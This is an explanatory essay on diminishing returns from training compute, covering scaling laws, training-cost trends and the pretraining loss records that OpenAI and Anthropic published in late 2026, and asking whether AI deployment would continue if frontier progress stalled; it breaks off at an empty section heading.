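# Diminishing returns on compute: frontier AI progress and the continued use of existing systems

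## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have improved their models largely by training them with more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. Returns on compute appear to diminish, with each equal increase yielding a smaller improvement than the last. Each further improvement in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, has therefore tended to require a multiple of the compute used for the previous one. For this reason, researchers and executives have repeatedly forecast, since at least 2019, that the field would run into a "compute wall."

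People who make the forecast often also claim that businesses have only begun to use existing models, and that deployment (putting an AI system to work for users or inside a business) would therefore continue for years even if frontier models stopped improving.

People were making both claims in late 2024. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, summarized press reports that OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, codenamed Orion, did not reliably beat GPT-4. Sparks added that companies were still adopting AI quickly, though many struggled to find value in it. The Stack's *Is an AI winter coming* collected opinions on the same reports. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the economics of ever-larger training runs would probably never make sense. Fergus Dyer-Smith, who runs an AI video company, thought the larger opportunity lay in applying the models to professional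 services. Marcus and Dyer-Smith could both be right, because the two claims are independent.

### How developers make and run a language model

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and produces more text. In pretraining, the first stage of development, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model's average error on text not used in training is its pretraining loss.

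In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Much of the compute at this stage goes into running the model, because it has to write out every attempt before it is graded. For this reason, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips work at a lower share of their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

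Inference means running the finished model. The amount of compute used for pretraining doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, but inference compute grows with every token generated. Models that reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, generate many more tokens per question and so use more inference compute.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on final training runs, which produce the released models. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and other research. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of research and development compute spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs' share of the computation is probably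 somewhat higher than their share of the spending.

Serving users (inference) takes an amount of compute comparable to research and training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its data release *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also estimated from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 compute spending was about $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference.

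### Three meanings of "compute wall"

People use the phrase for at least three different situations, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

A supply wall is a point at which developers cannot get more compute at any price. Epoch AI examined four possible limits on growth through 2030: electrical power, chip manufacturing, the stock of training data, and the unavoidable delays inside a very large training run. Data differs from the others because a shortage of text makes extra chips less useful without making them scarcer. A single company can hit a supply wall even when the world has not. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini 2026) reports that the company's stock-market prospectus lists the risk that these suppliers may serve themselves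 first. If the world did hit a supply wall, the leading laboratories could still grow for a while by taking a larger share of the existing compute, since Epoch AI estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A cost wall is the point at which more compute costs more than it earns. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion of revenue, a little over two dollars for each dollar of compute. By this rough test, the company is some way short of a cost wall. But the ratio leaves out salaries and every other expense, and it combines research with serving customers, so it doesn't show whether the next training run will pay for itself. Compute spending is also rising fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts compute and infrastructure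 at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future spending, some of it spread over as long as twenty years. That is about twelve years of revenue at the second quarter's rate, so the company is counting on much more growth.

A performance wall would mean that more compute no longer makes the model usefully better. The Orion reports suggested something like this for pretraining. Diminishing returns are a weaker condition. If every tenfold increase in compute produces the same step in ability, two steps take a hundredfold increase and three take a thousandfold, but ability keeps rising. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and training compute, describe roughly this kind of curve. A developer on such a curve would normally run out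 of money or chips long before more compute stopped improving the model, which is why arguments that start from diminishing returns so often end at a cost wall.

### Three kinds of gain

"Progress" also needs a definition. One kind of progress is a more capable frontier model. Epoch AI tracks this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score derived from many benchmarks. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

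Another kind is better or cheaper use of existing abilities. A company can give an old model tools, more time to reason, or a better scaffold (the software that takes it through a task in steps). Answers of the same quality can also get cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given level on five benchmarks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

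Buyers may not notice such a dramatic change. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built price indices from about 21,000 posted prices. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, and the price of a constant quality of model fell by about half. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Roodman and Zhu measure different things, and their results are consistent if buyers have been switching to models that do more work per question. A business satisfied with what an older model could do would get the savings, while one that always takes the newest model might pay about as much per task as before.

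The border between these two kinds of gain is blurry. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing part of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after initial training. These techniques include refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more compute. Refinement produces a new model, whereas extra time to reason leaves the parameters unchanged. But a model usually needs suitable training before it can make much use of that time.

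Wider adoption is another kind of gain, in which more people or firms use AI, or the same ones use it more intensively. For example, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Wider adoption and better models can each occur without the other.

### The forecasts of 2018 and 2019

The argument is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the compute behind well-known AI results had grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about tenfold a year.

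OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but saw room for it to continue for several more years. The largest training runs at the time used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Most neural-network compute went to inference, so companies could move some of those chips to training.

Jérôme Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same trend. In July 2019, VentureBeat (2019) reported Pesenti as saying that more compute still brought gains but that nobody could keep pace with tenfold growth each year. In a better-known interview with *Wired* that December, which Martin Ford quotes at length in *Rule of the Robots* (2021), Pesenti said that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold each year. An experiment might cost seven figures at the time, but it would never reach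 nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that." Pesenti said the field was going to hit the wall, and in many ways already had.

Pesenti was describing a cost wall. In the same answer, he granted that deep learning "tends to behave better" at larger scale. He also seems to have shifted from discussing compute to discussing cost between July and December. OpenAI's tenfold figure was for growth in compute, and cost grows more slowly because each dollar buys more compute every year.

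He soon turned out to be right about the pace. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* added later experiments to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, where the old trend called for about ten. A policy brief by Lohn and Musser (2022), *AI and Compute*, which borrowed OpenAI's title, also suggests a slowdown. They put one of the largest models of 2020 at 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 network, only twice the multiple that OpenAI had reported in 2018. They concluded that the earlier rate could not last.

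Growth after that was slower than tenfold a year but still very fast. Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models shows training compute growing fivefold a year since 2020, about a 10,000-fold increase in all. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the growth in training cost at an estimated 2.4 times a year since 2016, while Epoch AI's dashboard gives 3.5 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart a tenfold rise in cost since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly a doubling each year. If the cost of a $5 million experiment in 2019 had grown tenfold every year, its 2026 successor would have cost $50 trillion.

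Pesenti's ceiling no longer holds, though. Poleg's chart shows the most expensive run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, or nine figures, and the 2024 cost study projected that runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. How much a company can afford to spend on training depends on the revenue the model brings in, and in 2019 hardly anyone was selling access to a language model.

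Ford agreed with Pesenti that the gains from scaling were shrinking, and thought machines would need more fundamental innovations to understand the world as people do. But he expected any "AI winter" (a collapse of funding and interest, of which the field has had two) to be mild, because large companies had already built AI into their businesses. This is nearly the same as the second claim, though he made it before most businesses had anything like today's models.

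### Four possible outcomes

If the frontier can advance or stall, and deployment can continue or stall, there are four combinations. Each would leave different traces.

| | Deployment continues | Deployment stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier advances | New models beat older ones on tests with room left at the top, while use spreads and deepens | Scores keep rising, but the number of users and the amount they use level off |
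| Frontier stalls | Larger training runs yield no better models for well beyond the usual gap between releases, yet firms keep finding work for the models they have | Scores and use both flatten, and firms drop projects or let subscriptions lapse |

Scenario writers have separated the two questions in much the same way. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats adoption and the pace of technical progress as separate uncertainties, and AI causes less disruption in its "Slow Burn" scenario, where progress slows. The Brussels think tank CFG describes a "Plateau" scenario in which American investment dries up and smaller, cheaper models spread into local uses, which places it in the lower left of the table.

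In late 2026 the world is in the upper left. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August (Josh You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

Those revenue figures are good evidence that deployment is continuing, but they only weakly support the claim that it would continue if frontier models stopped improving. Customers may be paying for what last year's models could already do or for the added abilities of this year's, and total revenue doesn't distinguish between the two. Better evidence would come from cases where the model stays the same, such as an old model in a better scaffold or a workplace followed for months after it adopts a single system.

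The effect on deployment also depends on the kind of wall. After a performance wall, developers could shift chips from training to serving customers. Under a supply wall, training and serving would compete for the same chips. A cost wall might drive away the investors who fund both, which could hurt deployment even though existing models still worked as well as before.

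## What scaling theory means by diminishing returns

The idea that returns on compute diminish at a predictable rate comes from experiments in which researchers trained hundreds of language models of different sizes and compared their pretraining loss. The best-known scaling laws fitted to these results date from 2020 and 2022. Developers have since moved away from the training recipes published with them, but people on both sides of the compute-wall argument still reason from these laws.

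### The 2020 formulas

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They calculated each model's loss by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, reversing the sign and averaging over all the tokens. A model with a loss of 2 typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 14%, and a model with a loss of 0 would assign every correct token a probability of 100%.

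When one input was scarce and the others were plentiful, the loss closely followed a power law:

L = (K / X)^a

L is the loss and X is the amount of the scarce input, which can be the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) or the training compute (C). The exponent a sets how quickly the loss falls as X grows. K is a constant that depends on the text and on how the researchers split it into tokens. When X is compute, the formula assumes that the developer divides it optimally between model size and data.

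| Scarce input | K | a | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens, D | 5.4 × 10¹³ | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

Most talk of diminishing returns is based on the compute row. Ten to the power −0.05 is 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%. Halving the loss requires doubling the compute twenty times (1 divided by 0.05), which is about a million times as much compute (2²⁰).

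Compute has the smallest exponent because any increase in it must be split between more parameters and more data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to calculate the adjustments, so compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens therefore takes four times the compute.

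### Chinchilla and its correction

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. This turned out to be poor advice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer would increase each to about 3.2 times its previous level.

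They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it on a schedule during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, but a model examined partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. This made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it was. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

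To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and over four times its training text, and it performed better on nearly every test. Their formula for the loss, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, has three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because real text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Before rounding, the paper's estimates are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

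If a developer picks the best N and D for each compute budget C, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^−(αβ/(α+β)), or about C^−0.155. Halving the part of the loss above the floor E therefore takes roughly 90 times the compute.

These estimates were also flawed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colors of a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original fit implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had 20 and the paper's other two methods also gave about 20. The original fit's error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. A lead author on the 2022 paper traced the problem to the fitting software, which had stopped too early. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values,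 the best ratio is again about 20, and halving the excess loss takes about 49 times as much compute, rather than about 90 times.

The million-fold and 90-fold increases in compute are not directly comparable. The 2020 formula has no floor, so a million times the compute is what it takes to halve the whole loss, while 90 times is what it takes to halve only the part above the floor in the 2022 formula. For Chinchilla, the 2022 formula gives a loss of about 1.92, of which only 0.23 lies above the floor. Using 90 times the compute would reduce the loss to about 1.81, a fall of 6%. Under the 2020 formula, the same increase would cut the loss by 20%, so for a model of this size the 2022 formula predicts less improvement from added compute.

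The two laws roughly agree about smaller models. The Chinchilla curve has the same slope as the 2020 line at a loss of about 2.5, which corresponds to an amount of compute within the range that Kaplan and colleagues used. They may have fitted a straight line to part of a curve that flattens at higher compute. The comparison is approximate because the two teams trained on different text.

### How current training departs from the formulas

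A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found this guidance robust. But it leaves out the cost of running the model after training, so a company that expects heavy use may do better with a smaller model trained on far more text. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

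By the 2022 formula, a model like this would take about a fifth more training compute than Chinchilla and have a slightly higher loss (0.25 above the floor instead of 0.23), but it would need only about a ninth as much compute per token to run. This estimate is rough because 15 trillion training tokens is far more than the 500 billion in the largest runs used to fit the formula. It still shows why a developer might reasonably accept a worse return on training compute. Neither formula covers reinforcement learning or inference compute, which developers now also rely on.

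### Why the curves contain no wall

In the 2020 formula, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%. In the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase cuts the excess loss by about 30%, so Chinchilla's excess loss of 0.23 would fall to 0.16, then 0.11, then 0.08. These reductions shrink gradually and never stop, and the loss approaches the floor without reaching it.

The Chinchilla formula does allow for a performance wall if the text runs out. With D fixed, extra compute can only buy a larger model, which shrinks the A/N^α term and leaves B/D^β alone. If Chinchilla's developers had been stuck with 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could have removed only about 0.09 of the 0.23. (Hoffmann and colleagues never trained on the same text twice, so the formula has nothing to offer on how far repetition would help.)

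A smooth curve also doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their own law would fail at around 10²⁴ FLOP. Their recipe added training text so slowly that, at that point, the loss predicted from compute would drop below the lowest loss that amount of text could support. They conjectured that Transformer language models might reach their best possible performance near this point, though they thought the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

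Developers have since gone well past it. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models has kept falling since then. The conflict that Kaplan and colleagues noticed seems to have come mostly from their training recipe, since it largely disappears if training data grows as fast as model size.

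### What a small fall in loss is worth

Ten times the compute lowers prediction error by only 11%, but a small improvement on each step of a task can let a model finish much longer tasks.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and the longest task the model completes with probability s has a length of

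H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693, but a test made of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point. The task length H at even odds is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The evaluation group METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. The paper showed that such growth can continue even as gains in accuracy per step shrink.

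This argument addresses only the value of an improvement, which may still be very expensive. Nobody has established how errors per step depend on loss. If they fell at the same rate as the excess loss in the Chinchilla formula, each doubling of task length would still take 49 to 90 times the compute. A 50% chance of success is also a low standard. A business that needs a 99% chance could rely on the model with 99.9% accuracy per step for only about 10 steps.

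Sinha and colleagues also tested whether larger models can carry out more steps before failing. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or know any facts, so the test measured only whether it could keep following simple instructions.

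Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones. The gains from size didn't appear to diminish, although the team had at most four sizes from each model family and considered that too few to fit a scaling law.

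These results also show that errors are not independent. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have an 86% chance of completing 15 turns, but these models did far worse despite their near-perfect start. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a model had in its history, the more it made on later turns. Models with over 200 billion parameters performed well after a long history of correct answers, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate.

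Reasoning models did not have this weakness. In a separate test with many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 1,900. Developers have since replaced both models, but the result is still good evidence that short tests can hide large differences, since both would have looked almost perfect on one.

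How far this applies to real work is less clear. Independence can also fail in the other direction, because an agent that tests its work can often repair a mistake before it does harm. If it repaired nine errors out of ten, a model with 99% accuracy would effectively have 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for such corrections. They also note that real tasks offer many possible actions and often more than one correct plan, so success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for success on long tasks.

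### The case that the cost is unsustainable

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues were more pessimistic. They collected 1,058 papers on tasks such as image recognition and translation, and compared the computing power used for each model with its error rate. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance. At that rate, halving the error rate would take about 500 times the compute, with a margin of error from about 130 to 15,000 times.

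They also projected that, if these trends continued, cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times the compute and cost around $100 billion on the hardware of the day. Reaching 1% would cost about $10²⁰, more than the world's total wealth. They concluded that progress along current lines was becoming unsustainable and that researchers would need much more efficient methods.

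The $100 billion figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. Thompson and colleagues tried both a power law and an exponential, and the two fitted the data about equally well. But under the exponential, a 5% error rate would cost $10¹⁹, 100 million times as much. Neither curve is therefore a good guide to the point at which further progress becomes too expensive.

The projections also hold efficiency fixed. In the same data, three years of better algorithms improved results about as much as ten times the compute, so at that pace, better algorithms would take 15 years to supply the missing factor of 100,000. Thompson and colleagues presented their figures to show how much improvement was needed, and didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. Their assumption that the costs would be prohibitive has held up worst. Nobody would spend $100 billion on a slightly better image classifier, but Anthropic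 alone has now committed more than five times that to compute for models that can do many kinds of work.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In an essay for Forethought, Ord applies a similar argument to language models. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With the 2020 exponent, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem with such a high power tractable. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, and in most areas of life people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a noticeable improvement. Ord takes the scaling laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling."

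The numbers are right, but the twentieth power depends on measuring accuracy against a loss of zero, which no model could reach. In the Chinchilla formula, accuracy in Ord's sense can never exceed 0.59 with any amount of compute. If accuracy instead means closeness to the lowest possible loss, the compute required grows with about the sixth power, which is still steep. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that distance from the lowest possible loss would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in loss might improve quality significantly.

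Ord also sees the Chinchilla results as worse than a power law, because the chart of loss against compute bends where a power law would be straight. The floor can explain at least part of this bend, because a power law with a constant added to it curves on such a chart even if the excess loss keeps falling at the same rate.

Ord argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each level of quality without changing how steeply that requirement rises. This is true of the curve, but the reductions compound over time. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three, for a combined gain of about twelvefold a year. At that pace, a millionfold gain would take about five and a half years, with a factor of about 2,200 from more compute multiplied by about 450 from better algorithms. Ord accepts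 that progress over time has been impressive even though progress per unit of resources has not. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long developers can keep increasing the resources.

### Whether loss measures anything that matters

Gary Marcus objects to the measure itself because he thinks predicting text well is not the same as understanding it. If he is right, the loss could keep falling without models gaining the abilities people want. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would lead to better performance on relevant language tasks.

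Chinchilla and Gopher are fairly easy to compare because they had the same training compute and nearly the same design. Chinchilla was better at predicting every collection of text in a standard set, and this lower loss came with broadly better performance on other tests. It scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a test with exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and did better in 51 of them. On a separate set of 62 varied tasks, it did worse than Gopher on only four.

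The exceptions give Marcus some support. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, where one might most hope to see understanding. The two models also produced toxic text at about the same rate, so a lower loss didn't improve everything a developer might care about.

The debate revived in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in prediction is key to understanding the advance of AI as a whole. The AI writer Mowshowitz was more cautious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he called loss a good candidate for one measure of intelligence.

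Marcus's objection also weakens the case that AI progress is hitting a wall, because if loss is a poor guide to ability, small improvements in loss are poor evidence that ability is leveling off. A business deciding whether to pay for a new model cares about the tasks the model completes, whether or not that counts as understanding.

### The choice of unit

Whether returns diminish depends partly on what one counts as a unit of capability. Imagine a line of models in which each generation takes ten times the compute of the last and makes half as many errors per step. If errors are independent, the models would compare as follows:

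| Training compute | Accuracy per step | Steps completed at even odds | Chance of finishing a 200-step job | Steps at even odds per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 69 | 13% | 69 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 138 | 37% | 14 |
| 100 | 99.75% | 277 | 61% | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.875% | 554 | 78% | 0.55 |

With each generation, the gain in accuracy halves while the gain in task length doubles. A customer with a 200-step job would see two large gains of similar size and then a smaller one. Even measured in task length, returns per unit of compute fall steeply, because each generation doubles the length but uses ten times the compute.

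Each of these units suits a different question. For a cost wall, the relevant unit is money. In this example, revenue would have to grow tenfold with each doubling of task length to keep up with compute. That seems unlikely if customers pay by the step, but it could happen when a model becomes able to take over a whole job. Ord similarly notes that financial returns might rise much faster than technical measures of quality. If they rose faster than costs, Ord adds, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. The spending would also make sense if the companies merely expected such returns, or feared losing customers to a rival with a better model.

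## What the records of frontier models show

Researchers fitted the scaling laws to experiments in which they knew the size, data and compute of every model. The companies that build frontier models rarely publish those figures. For most of the period since GPT-4, outsiders had to use press leaks and benchmark scores to judge whether progress was slowing. That changed somewhat in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their own models.

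### The reports of November 2024

The idea that AI progress has hit a wall took its current form from three news stories published within about a week. The Information, in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, reported that employees who had tried OpenAI's Orion model found that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg, in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

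Both stories relied on unnamed people who knew the projects. The stories compared each model's performance with what its developer had hoped for, and the public could not check either one. Neither outlet had figures for loss or compute.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that spring, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that "the 2010s were the age of scaling." He knew the subject well, but he had just founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, to pursue a different approach, and he gave no data. His remark covered only pretraining, and he still thought scaling mattered, as long as developers scaled the right thing.

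OpenAI released Orion, its largest model so far, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people took it as confirmation of diminishing returns. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as they did for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. Yet GPT-4.5 did worse on hard math and science problems than o1, a cheaper reasoning model OpenAI had already released. Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger," and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July.

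According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning, the team behind GPT-4.5 treated pretraining as a form of compression and measured success more by loss on unseen text than by benchmarks. By that measure the model improved on its predecessors, although OpenAI didn't publish the numbers until 21 months later.

### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI tested each model on the same code, which it had taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. As in the scaling-law experiments, the loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token.

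GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a 40% chance, and the later model gave it 47%.

The decline was very uneven. Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate but would take one at the later rate. METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

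Any acceleration is surprising, because scaling laws predict a gradual slowdown if compute grows by the same multiple each year and nothing else changes.

But the slow line averages over two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within about a year of each other. It then barely moved for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, as Mowshowitz points out. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other work done after pretraining. The earlier rate of at least 0.08 a year makes 0.156 a year look less extraordinary, though it is still about twice as fast.

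The leaks of 2024 were right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, at least in the models it sold. GPT-4.5 is the exception, with a loss of about 0.876, which OpenAI's other models did not reach until around GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI therefore knew how to build a better predictor by early 2025 but kept selling worse ones, presumably because they cost much less to run, so part of the stall reflects which models it chose to release. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the new figures as support for his argument throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring compared with reinforcement learning.

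### What loss leaves out

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on capability tests are very different. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several such cases from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
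| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning. The figure for o3 therefore describes its base model, which was evidently about as good a predictor as GPT-4o's. Reinforcement learning then taught o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, which makes a great difference on a math test but cannot affect the base model's loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise credits much of the 22-point gap to reinforcement learning.

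GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, mostly by being a better predictor, and o1 gained 15.5 points with no improvement in prediction. GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run still produced a more capable model, but customers could already get a bigger gain for less money, which helps explain its poor reception. A developer looking at these numbers in early 2025 had good reason to spend its next dollar on reasoning.

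Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss record on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was also the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki had proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. For example, a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.

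机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a record that runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier models, and its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released.

Each company measured loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one can't be compared with a loss of 0.8 at the other. The rates at which the losses fell are somewhat more comparable. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The pause from 2023 to 2025 was therefore specific to OpenAI, and general limits on pretraining explain it poorly.

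### Trends in capability

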